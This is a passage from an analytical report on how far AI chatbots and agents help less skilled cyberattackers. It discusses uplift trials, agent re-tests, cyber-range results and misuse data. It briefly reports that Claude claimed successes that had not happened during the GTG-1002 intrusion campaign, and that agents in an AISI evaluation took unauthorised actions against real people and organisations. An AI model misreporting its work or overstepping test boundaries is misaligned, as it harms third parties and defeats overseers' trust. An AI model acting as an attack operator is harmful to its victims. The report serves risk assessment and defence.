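| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 7 of 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia (easy) | 10 of 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | 1 of 4 | 10, unsolved | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 2 of 4 | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

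The student solved four of the five, including the one rated hard. She made many more attempts than the others, but each took less time than the others' average. On CorpoFeed she had to do one calculation by hand because the agent could not use the necessary tool properly, and someone with less IT experience might have given up.

This is a useful description of how a technically capable beginner can use an agent, but it does not measure uplift. Nobody knows how many challenges the student would have solved without AI. The competitors don't provide an AI-free baseline either, since only 31% of them had never used AI in their work. They also volunteered for the survey and reported their own times.

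The student's account does resemble RAND's finding about early questions. Before the study, she had not known how or where to start, and the agent helped by suggesting approaches and dividing the work into small steps. That makes the onboarding explanation a little more plausible, though one person's experience is not much evidence.

### What "no significant uplift" implies about risk

The results from RAND and Meta do not rule out a risk from chatbots in the hands of less skilled attackers, because a result that is not statistically significant is compatible with a real effect as well as with none. In the earlier risk sum, raising attackers' success rate from 2% to 3% increased the yearly damage from $10 million to $15 million. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect that change reliably. The median size of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their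 experts was 110 people in total. An effect far too small for a typical trial to find can therefore still matter when many people attempt attacks.

One remedy, which Kelly and colleagues recommend, is to report the range of effects that fit the data instead of only whether the result is significant. They also want a stricter standard for new claims, under which chance alone would produce the result less than 0.5% of the time. This would reduce false alarms, but studies would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. Without the extra participants, researchers would miss real dangers more often, which could be the worse mistake in a decision about safety.

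The null results are good evidence that a 2025 chatbot did not enable an ordinary novice to carry out a difficult attack within a working day. If none of 78 people completes a task, the true success rate for similar people under the same conditions is probably below 4%. RAND's participants did nearly that badly on the harder chains, even with AI. The results are much weaker evidence about easy attacks, where novices may have gained a good deal.

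The finding also applies only to the kind of help participants had. With a chatbot, a novice has to carry out each step and report what happened, whereas an agent can do this work itself. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running on models from 2026, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. This is the most serious objection to being reassured by the trial, because the agent solved the same tasks, so the objection doesn't depend on how those tasks compare with others.

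Newer models may also give better advice to people who still use chatbots. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of the biology trial in which novices with AI did no better than those without it. The mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice might not have changed the outcome, but the result depended on the models as well as on the novices' lack of practical skill.

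Models' cyber ability has also improved quickly. If the 4.7-month doubling time had continued, the time horizon would have grown about ninefold between September 2025, when RAND's trial began, and December 2026. Newer models have exceeded AISI's earlier projections. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). The range imitates the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). None of this measures uplift, but it makes a null result from 2025 a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

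Trial participants also differ from attackers, because researchers cannot recruit criminals and instead use volunteers with other motives and less to gain. People get better at using AI with practice, and an expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first but much more after six months. A trial tests only a few ways of attacking, and finding no uplift on one does not rule it out on the others. Completion rates measure only the chance of success, which is one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' risk models.

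Trials can also overstate how much AI would help in a real attack. Capture-the-flag challenges usually have no defenders who might notice an intruder, and real defenders may get help from AI too. A large gain in such an exercise could therefore shrink or disappear against a well-run network.

Repeating a trial for every new model would answer some of these objections, but it is expensive because each trial needs new participants, whereas researchers can rerun a benchmark at little cost. By the time RAND published its results in May 2026, the newer models that solved all its challenges were already publicly available.

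## Agents that run the attack as well as write the code

The models that solved RAND's challenges in 2026 worked as agents, while those in its trial only advised people and wrote code for them.

### Adviser, author and operator

A model can have one of three roles in an attack. An adviser explains techniques and suggests what to try. An author of code also writes the programs, but a person runs them, copies any error messages back to the model and decides what to do next. An operator runs the programs, reads the results and chooses the next step without waiting for a person.

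| Task | Model as adviser | Model as author of code | Model as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Writing the code | Person | Model | Model |
| Running the code | Person | Person | Model |
| Reading errors and results | Person | Person, who can paste them to the model | Model |
| Choosing the next step | Person, with suggestions | Person, with suggestions | Model |

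Running code mostly takes time and set-up, so handing it to an agent mainly saves effort. Reading errors takes some understanding, unless the user just pastes them back into the model. Choosing the next step takes the most skill, particularly inside an unfamiliar network.

An AI adviser can tell a novice that a computer's settings are worth looking at, and an AI author can supply the harmless script that lists them, but the novice may not understand the resulting list. An AI operator reads the list and acts on it. It is also more likely to notice when a script runs but does the wrong thing, because its own next step will probably fail.

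A model's role depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps in a row. The same model that gives advice in a chat window can carry out an attack when it runs inside scaffolding. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is general-purpose scaffolding, and developers have also published open-source scaffolding specifically for penetration testing. Many cases fall between advising and operating, since a person may let an agent run routine commands but require approval for others. The degree of autonomy in an attack therefore depends on how often a person has to step in and how much skill that takes.

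### RAND's re-test with agents

For the re-test, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent took less than an hour per challenge and cost less than $20 in model fees for all the challenges combined. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a program stopped responding.

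There were two plausible reasons why people with chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges in the trial: the models didn't know enough, or the participants couldn't use what the models knew. The re-test shows that neither a skilled person nor a long working day is necessary, which suggests that the participants' role was a serious bottleneck. But the agent ran on newer models as well as doing more of the work. Separating the two effects would require running the 2025 models as agents, or giving the 2026 models to novices as chatbots. The distinction matters less for assessing present risk, since an attacker can now have both the better model and the better scaffolding.

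The re-test also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could have got the same results. They accept that installation may still daunt some non-technical users, but point out that a chatbot can help with it. Their inference is reasonable given how little the researchers contributed, but a novice might describe the goal badly or give up when the agent got stuck. Only a trial with novices would show how often that happens.

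One model also found another model's earlier progress against the same target and used it to save time and money. Some of the recorded effort may therefore be lower than a fresh target would have required. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if an organisation only partly cleans up after a break-in, a later agent may be able to continue where the previous intruder stopped.

They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The re-test supports this for systems like those in the challenges. It is weaker evidence about companies' networks, because the designers of a capture-the-flag challenge make sure a solution exists and usually include no defenders. The researchers want future tests to include people or systems that can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost more to build and that the results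 will depend on how good the defenders are.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges resemble a real intrusion more closely than separate challenges do, because the attacker has to get through a whole network. AISI has built several, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated small company network with weak defenses. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

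Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos completed the 32-step attack, called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6. The newer version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

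Even a 30% completion rate requires very reliable work, however. If all 32 steps had to succeed and each had the same independent chance, it would imply about 96% reliability per step, and a 60% rate would imply about 98%. The automated emulation plans described earlier ran only 84% of their steps after repair. An agent that can retry or find another route may not need such high reliability at each step, which is a large part of why an operator is more dangerous than a fixed sequence of generated commands.

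These early ranges were easier to attack because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned new ranges with security software on the machines and defenders responding in real time.

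AISI carried out part of that plan with Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built. It spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The simulated company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate domains and runs automated security software. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate route for the attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network and no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the main result, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds the times and costs.

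| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which suggests a true success rate above roughly 78% under the same conditions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

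The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its previous ranges. They were given only a goal and wrote whatever code they needed, whereas most of the studies of generated code gave a model a documented technique and asked for a program. A test of whether models can reproduce known techniques would miss much of this ability.

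The result has several limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. It had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and, unusually for today, had no cloud services. The attack may have been harder because the network had no real users and none of the neglected old systems that most organisations accumulate.

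The most awkward limit is a misconfiguration in the range that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that an agent can take over a hardened network once it has some internal access, but weaker evidence that it can get in from outside.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security abilities, tested models against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium tasks, even though it succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy.

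According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection would help only if somebody responded in time.

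### Networks that fight back

Zero Energy had no security team, so it cannot show what happens when defenders respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders to simulated networks. The researchers first ran their attacking agent on training networks that did not react, and it compromised every machine. They then compared attacks with and without defending agents on the same infrastructure. They tried several defensive strategies, such as guarding a chokepoint and protecting each machine separately. They later tested AI defenders on unpublished scenarios from a supplier of military and government ranges.

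The attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack, according to Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*. In several of the military scenarios, the defenders stopped the attack completely. Alias Robotics develops defensive AI, so it has an obvious interest in this result. The wide range suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the network and the defensive strategy.

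A simulated defender has an advantage over a real one because it can close connections without disrupting customers or colleagues. If a company's defences shut down its own services, they cause some of the harm an attacker would. The experiments also predate GPT-6 Astra, so a newer attacker might do better, though a newer defender might too. The comparison is good evidence that success against a passive network can greatly overstate success against an actively defended one, but it doesn't show how the strongest current agents would do against a competent security team.

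### Agents in real intrusions

Anthropic disclosed the best-known early case in November 2025. It had detected a group using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes this as the first publicly known state-backed campaign to use a leading model as a "core operator", where earlier attackers had used models as helpers.

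Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. That percentage is hard to interpret, because a few decisions can matter more than thousands of routine actions. People chose the targets and built the scaffolding, and their group seems to have been well resourced. Claude also sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so somebody had to check its work. GTG-1002 shows that agents can do much of a capable team's work, but it provides little evidence about what a novice could have done with the same model.

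A year later, Google's threat researchers reported that they had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time" (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The evidence came from a server that one attacker had left exposed. The attacker's agents studied newly released fixes for popular web applications, worked out which flaws the fixes corrected, and wrote and ran code to exploit them. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the attacker seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

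This system fully ran one stage of an attack, but a person still had to set it up and decide what to do with any access it gained. A note in its settings labelled it a pilot. Google found other attackers using open-source scaffolding made for penetration testing, including criminals seeking money and groups suspected of spying for China. Their agents could find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and adjust to the target's responses. Google thinks they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

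Automation also produces many failures. Google's researchers complained of a flood of AI-written exploits that look right and supposedly work but don't. An attacker whose agent tests its own code can easily discard these failures, but defenders may waste time investigating them.

The NCSC's account is the broadest of the three. Its post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agents to probe their internet-facing systems in quick succession. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some incidents caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work by agents or people. Martin (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that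 one of the open-source tools was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

The agency did not quantify the rise, and more AI-assisted attacks need not mean more attacks overall, since established attackers may have changed their tools. Noisy agents are also easier to notice than careful people, which could make them seem a larger share of the threat than they are. Three weeks earlier, officials were warning of a coming surge, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The experts' observation is compatible with the rise the agency reported, because the attacks in the November post mostly used old weaknesses.

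### Old weaknesses, used faster

In the same post, the NCSC makes the best argument against treating these attacks as new. It wrote that none of the weaknesses was novel and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The weaknesses included passwords left in shared code, unchanged factory-set passwords, and badly configured systems. RAND's experts had judged that even amateurs could exploit lapses of this kind. The NCSC also thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

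Yet the agency also credits these frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The two remarks are compatible because an agent can speed up an attack without changing the kind of attack it is. It can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, try every password it finds, learn immediately from error messages and do all this cheaply against many targets. Few people would have had the patience to perform so many actions, even though each may be familiar.

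In the risk sum, this mainly raises the number of attempts. In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers made 10 attempts each and caused $10 million of damage. Suppose agents let each attacker make 100 attempts but, because they are noisy, halve the success rate from 2% to 1%. The attackers would then succeed 1,000 times and cause $50 million of damage. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would conclude that agents had made attackers less dangerous. The increase would not continue indefinitely, because there are only so many badly protected targets and some victims would fix their systems.

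The comparison with a "typical" attacker also leaves out less skilled attackers. A tool can give an experienced criminal no new abilities and still greatly help someone who had never managed to use such tools. The NCSC's remark is therefore consistent with substantial uplift for novices, although the agency did not say how many of the attackers were novices.

### When the person contributes little but intent

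Uplift is still a meaningful quantity when a model acts as operator, but it no longer has much to do with improving a person's ability. With an adviser, the outcome depends on how well the person understands and applies the advice. With an operator, a rough formula is:

person's chance of success = chance of getting the agent to work on the task × chance that the agent succeeds

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time when it is set up properly. A novice with a 70% chance of setting it up properly would succeed 42% of the time, and an expert with a 95% chance would succeed 57% of the time. If their success rates without AI were 2% and 50%, the novice would gain 40 percentage points and the expert 7. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent that runs the attack could narrow the gap between novices and experts without teaching the novice anything. "Substitution" would be a more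 accurate word than "uplift" for most of the novice's gain.

When an agent runs the attack itself, tests of the agent alone also become more informative about novices. If a user only has to state a goal, the agent's success rate is a reasonable first estimate of the user's. OpenAI takes a similar view in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, which includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition does not mention the skill of the person who supplies that goal.

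The formula leaves out whatever an expert adds after the agent has started. AISI thinks a person steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. If good steering makes a large difference, experts could keep or even extend their lead on the hardest targets. Trials with people would therefore still be worth running, but participants should direct agents instead of consulting chatbots.

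Besides intent, an attacker needs a suitable target, a model whose safeguards won't block the attack, and a way to profit from the access without being caught. Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took less than a day, well within the $1,000 and several days that RAND's scale allows for an amateur operation. Safeguards may be a larger obstacle for now, since AISI ran its test with them off. But KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

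In one case there was also no harmful intent. In July 2026, agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some of the safety filters. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs it examined, and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Uplift compares an attacker's results with and without AI, so it cannot measure this kind of risk, where there is no attacker.

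## What attackers have used generated code for

The GTG-1002 campaign and the exposed server that Google found became public partly because they were unusual. To learn what attackers ordinarily do with generated code, researchers have to count many cases, which they can do at several points between the request and the attack. A company that runs a model sees what people ask for. An antivirus company sees finished files that people upload for checking or that reach its customers' computers. Sometimes an attacker carelessly leaves logs where researchers can find them. Hardly anyone sees every stage of a single attack, so the available counts cover different stages of different people's work.

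### What people asked the model to do

Guru and colleagues sorted 832 banned accounts, active between March 2025 and March 2026, by ATT&CK technique. Their 13,873 observations cover 482 techniques, including sub-techniques, and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. An observation means that an account used one of Anthropic's Claude models for a technique, not that the code worked or that anybody ran it against a victim.

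Malware development was the most common technique, with 560 accounts. Many also wanted to make their programs harder to detect.

| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
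| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers collect data and weaken security software after a break-in, but they can write the programs for both beforehand. Moving between machines, known as lateral movement, depends much more on what the intruder finds inside. Only 54 accounts used a model for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations.

So attackers seem to have wanted code more than help inside a victim's network. But there are other possible reasons for the low number. Many attackers may never have got into a network, and some who did may already have had tools for moving around it. Anthropic may also have banned accounts before their owners got that far. An account's record ends when it is banned, so early detection makes the later stages of an attack look rarer.

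The pattern shifted slightly between the two halves of the year. Observations of malware development and similar preparation fell by 12%, and those of phishing fell by 8.6%. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both periods, but the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher on Anthropic's own score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%.

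Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move towards live operations, including by people with low or moderate skill. They accept that better detection may explain part of it. The jump in ratings is much larger than the change in behaviour, and could come from a small rise in scores if many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium. The changes in technique are probably a better guide than the ratings, and they suggest a modest shift.

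The researchers' sample cannot support their conclusion that more attackers are using AI, because they selected accounts whose activity was detailed enough to classify. The sample leaves out the other accounts that Anthropic banned, misuse that Anthropic never noticed, customers of other companies, and everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. About 80% of the selected accounts used Claude Code, perhaps partly because an agent's long record of actions is easier to classify than a short chat.

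Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts, to find out whether AI was giving attackers unusual techniques. MITRE lists the known malware and hacking tools that use each technique. The median observation involved a technique that 55 of these programs already used. Fewer than 2.5% involved a technique used by one known program or none.

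This is good evidence that most people were asking for new versions of familiar things, but weaker evidence that the new versions added nothing. Some of the programs on MITRE's list are the private malware of particular groups, which a novice could not download, and a familiar technique can still be new to the person using it.

### Malware in collections and on computers

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples with some link to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) and looked for them in data from its customers. Only 12 had appeared on computers that ran the company's protection software.

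Unit 42 counted a sample as linked to AI if AI played a part in its operation, its delivery or just its branding, so an ordinary cryptocurrency miner could count because its filename included "ChatGPT". The samples that never reached a customer were mostly researchers' demonstrations, files that security teams submitted to test their own defences, and conventional malware with AI branding. Some of the demonstration ransomware gave a payment address from which nobody can recover the money.

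The 12 include fewer than 12 separate examples of AI-written malware. Eight are versions of FunkSec according to the company's list, although its text counts seven. Several research teams think FunkSec's developer wrote the ransomware partly with a language model. Unit 42 adds that the developer produced the versions within six days, a pace it considers suggestive of AI, but programmers often rebuild a program several times in one day. The most widespread of the 12, a fake recipe application found in more than 50 organisations, was linked to AI mainly by its branding.

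On the other hand, 12 could be a serious undercount. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of the 405 files by their hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters a single character. The search would have missed a slightly modified version on a customer's computer, and models make modified versions easy to produce. The data from customers' computers also covered only December 2024 to June 2025, so they could not include malware from the 14 months before publication. Palo Alto Networks concludes that malware authors have not yet managed to use AI to get past defended systems, but these data cannot support that conclusion for August 2026.

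Arctic Wolf, another security company, found far more files. It used pattern-matching rules to search several malware collections for signs of AI-written code, and got 22,331 matches from February 2025 to February 2026. When it collected the files, signature-based antivirus software, which recognises malware by known patterns, did not flag 39% of them. The company could connect only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known targeted attacks, known attackers or criminal groups seeking money.

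As with the *MalGEN* samples, a lack of detections does not show that a file works, and some of these files may not be malicious. A rule that looks for emoji in a type of Windows script produced 30% of the matches, and emoji in other code account for another 9%. Models often put emoji in code, but some people do too. An innocent script could match the rule as easily as a malicious one. Arctic Wolf's staff analysed 92 files by hand, but they chose them partly for variety and novelty, so this sample cannot show what proportion of the whole collection would have worked. Some files in the collection failed as soon as they started.

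Arctic Wolf also suggests that the unattributed files came overwhelmingly from unknown or less skilled authors. The authors are unknown, but that is poor evidence of low skill, because careful attackers are hard to identify. It would help to know what share of ordinary malware the company can attribute in the same way.

Its monthly figures are less dramatic than its conclusions. Submissions rose from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which Arctic Wolf connects with the 20 January release of R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. There is no count from before the release, so it is unclear how much of the rise was new. Submissions averaged about 1,870 a month from March to August 2025 and about 1,850 from September to January. The figures are incomplete, but they are more consistent with a practice that quickly became common and then levelled off than with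 one that kept spreading.

Palo Alto Networks and Arctic Wolf seem to disagree because they measured different things. Palo Alto Networks looked for particular files on its customers' computers, while Arctic Wolf checked whether scanners recognised files in a collection. A novice's experiment that no scanner recognised and that never reached a victim would count towards both Arctic Wolf's 39% and the 97% of samples that Palo Alto Networks never saw on a protected computer. The companies agree that software which watches what a program does can catch AI-written malware, though each was judging its own products.

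Both collections are likely to miss code whose AI origin has left no trace. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, an interview by Zorz (2026), Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security, describes the usual signs: neat comments that explain each function, log messages that all have the same structure, and emoji. The comments disappear when a programmer compiles the code into a form that the computer can run directly. When attackers deliberately disguise their code, the remaining signs are harder to interpret. In her work at HUMAN Security, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI.

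Rules like Arctic Wolf's therefore work best on scripts by people who did not clean up the model's output. A more careful attacker could use generated code for years without appearing in such a count. Anthropic, by contrast, knows that its model wrote the code but often cannot see what happened to it afterwards.

Commercial interests also influence how companies present their numbers. A security company gains if customers believe that a threat is real and that its products stop it, and both Palo Alto Networks and Arctic Wolf reach that conclusion. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) likewise promotes a Google product that defends against the attacks it warns about. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. These interests do not make the counts wrong, but they are a good reason to give the counts more weight than the headlines above them.

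### Logs that attackers left exposed

Attackers' own records can show both their use of AI and its results. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's research group Talos studied logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online, including their requests to Claude Code and other coding tools. Safeguards prevented little of the activity, which Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, sorts into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for vulnerabilities. The last category includes penetration testing and bug bounties, which companies pay people for reporting flaws.

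Four of the cases include figures for both the work done and the outcome.

| Operation | Recorded activity | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and source code through a publicly known flaw | 9,180 machines on the target list | Data from 54 systems |
| Testing the security of shops, health sites and other web services | 64 sessions with AI; about 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack | No successful login in that attack |
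| Getting into paid AI services and live cameras | Two sessions with more than 4,200 actions by the AI tool | Several camera recordings; failure to take over a server |
| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines | 814 accessible machines running one file-sharing program | Up to 582 machines mining at once, and payments received |

The amount of activity is a poor guide to success, because an agent that takes thousands of actions may just be repeating a failed approach. But a low success rate can be enough for a criminal. The password thief got data from only about 0.6% of the listed machines, but the work was automated and there were still 54 victims.

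The mining operation made money, but the logs don't show the attacker using AI to create or run the mining tools. The attacker did use an AI assistant to manage servers and repair other software, which might have saved time. An investigator who found the assistant and the mining programs together could easily have counted this as an AI-enabled attack. The break-ins relied on default or weak passwords, and the surviving conversations contain no evidence that AI helped with them.

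It can also be unclear whether someone is an attacker. One person in the logs used AI to help with more than 40 reports of security flaws and appeared to be working legitimately within a company's bug bounty programme. The person who tested shops and health sites seemed to be doing some genuine consultancy, but also did things they probably didn't have permission to do. A count of people using AI to look for vulnerabilities would include both.

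Talos's sample favours careless attackers, because careful ones protect their logs, but some of the attackers in it were skilled. One group had built a system that could run an attack from the first research to a lasting foothold without human help, and had compromised several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Biasini reports that skilled users achieved much more with AI than novices did. The published cases do not show how common any of this activity is, because they were selected to show its range and there is no total number of logs to compare them with.

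### What would show that more attacks succeed

As with the rise the NCSC reported, more AI-enabled attacks need not mean more attacks overall. The security company CrowdStrike reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025, according to News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026). Suppose 100 criminal groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If 20 groups use AI in the first year and 38 in the second, AI-enabled attacks rise by 90%, from 200 to 380, but the total remains 1,000. CrowdStrike's figure may reflect more than existing attackers adopting AI, but the percentage alone is not enough to establish that.

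Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and compared how attackers got in with the techniques that banned Anthropic users had sought help with. Phishing made up 44% of those users' techniques for gaining access, but its share of breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

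That is a reasonable reading, but the number of phishing breaches could have risen while their share stayed the same, for example if phishing breaches and all other breaches had both doubled. Verizon also excludes fraud against individuals, where fluent AI-written messages might help attackers more.

The exploitation of vulnerabilities made up another 32% of the users' access techniques, and here the breach records did change. It had become the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, while the misuse of stolen passwords, previously the most common, had fallen to 13%. This change is consistent with generated code helping attackers exploit flaws, but defenders were also falling behind, which would also produce it. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median organisation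 had 50% more of them to fix. Verizon's figures cannot separate the two explanations.

A real effect could also be too small to notice in the total. Suppose attackers who adopt generated code account for 10% of all successful attacks, and the code raises their number of successes by half. The total rises by only 5%. Verizon gets its cases from almost a hundred organisations, and a change in which organisations contribute could easily move the total by more than that. The lack of a visible jump is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

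These data also end too early to show the effects of recent agents. Verizon's data on breaches end in October 2025, Arctic Wolf's files in February 2026 and Anthropic's accounts in March 2026. The NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September 2026. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, describes attackers moving from basic requests to systems of several agents that work on their own.

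Starting from successful attacks and working backwards would be more convincing. Investigators would need to recover the code from the victim's system, match it to the attacker's requests, and show that it carried out a step on which the attack depended. They would also need some idea of what the attacker could have done without it. If the attacker had previously failed at the same step, that would be good evidence that the code made a difference, especially if no public tool could have done the job.

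Talos described a password thief who used AI to turn public research on a flaw into an automated collection system. The thief's files contained data from 54 systems. Talos judged the thief to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer, so AI may well have made the operation possible. But Talos had no record of the thief's conversations with the model or of what the thief had achieved before using AI. A set of similar cases with those records would be much better evidence about uplift than another count of malware samples.

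Researchers could also follow the same criminal groups before and after they begin to use generated code. They should record both the number of successful attacks and the success rate for each group. Comparing these groups with similar ones that had not adopted AI would help rule out the effects of changes that affected everyone, such as a newly discovered flaw in popular software. The groups might still differ in other ways, since ambitious groups may adopt AI early and might have grown anyway.

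Account bans might offer a better test, because the model's developer chooses when they happen. If developers and investigators could match banned accounts to victims, they could see whether those attackers' successes fell more after the ban than those of similar attackers who kept their access. However, a developer may be most likely to notice attackers when they are unusually busy, so their activity might have declined even without a ban. Attackers can also switch models, as one person in Talos's logs did after meeting resistance from a model with safeguards. A clear fall after bans would be good evidence that generated code had been producing extra successes, but no fall could mean either that the code had added little or that the attackers had quickly found a replacement.

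## Where less skilled attackers gain most and least

An attack usually fails if any necessary step fails, so help with one step may raise the chance of success a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other steps. Doubling the success rate of any step doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but a success rate of 80% cannot double. Help can change the outcome most at the bottleneck, the step that fails most often, because that step has the most room for improvement.

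### A four-step example

Suppose an attacker has to prepare tools, get into a network, reach the machines that matter, and then steal data and get paid for it. The numbers in this table are invented, and each step's chance of success assumes that the earlier steps worked.

| Step | Expert | Novice | Novice with generated code | Novice with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
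| Getting in | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Reaching the right machines | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Stealing data and getting paid | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Whole attack | 1.2% | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.016% (1 in 6,250) | 0.45% (1 in 222) |

A model that wrote perfect code would raise the expert's chance of success at the first step to 1, but the overall chance would rise only from 1.2% to 1.5%, because a lack of tools rarely stopped the expert. Perfect help with the third step, the expert's bottleneck, would raise the overall chance to 6%.

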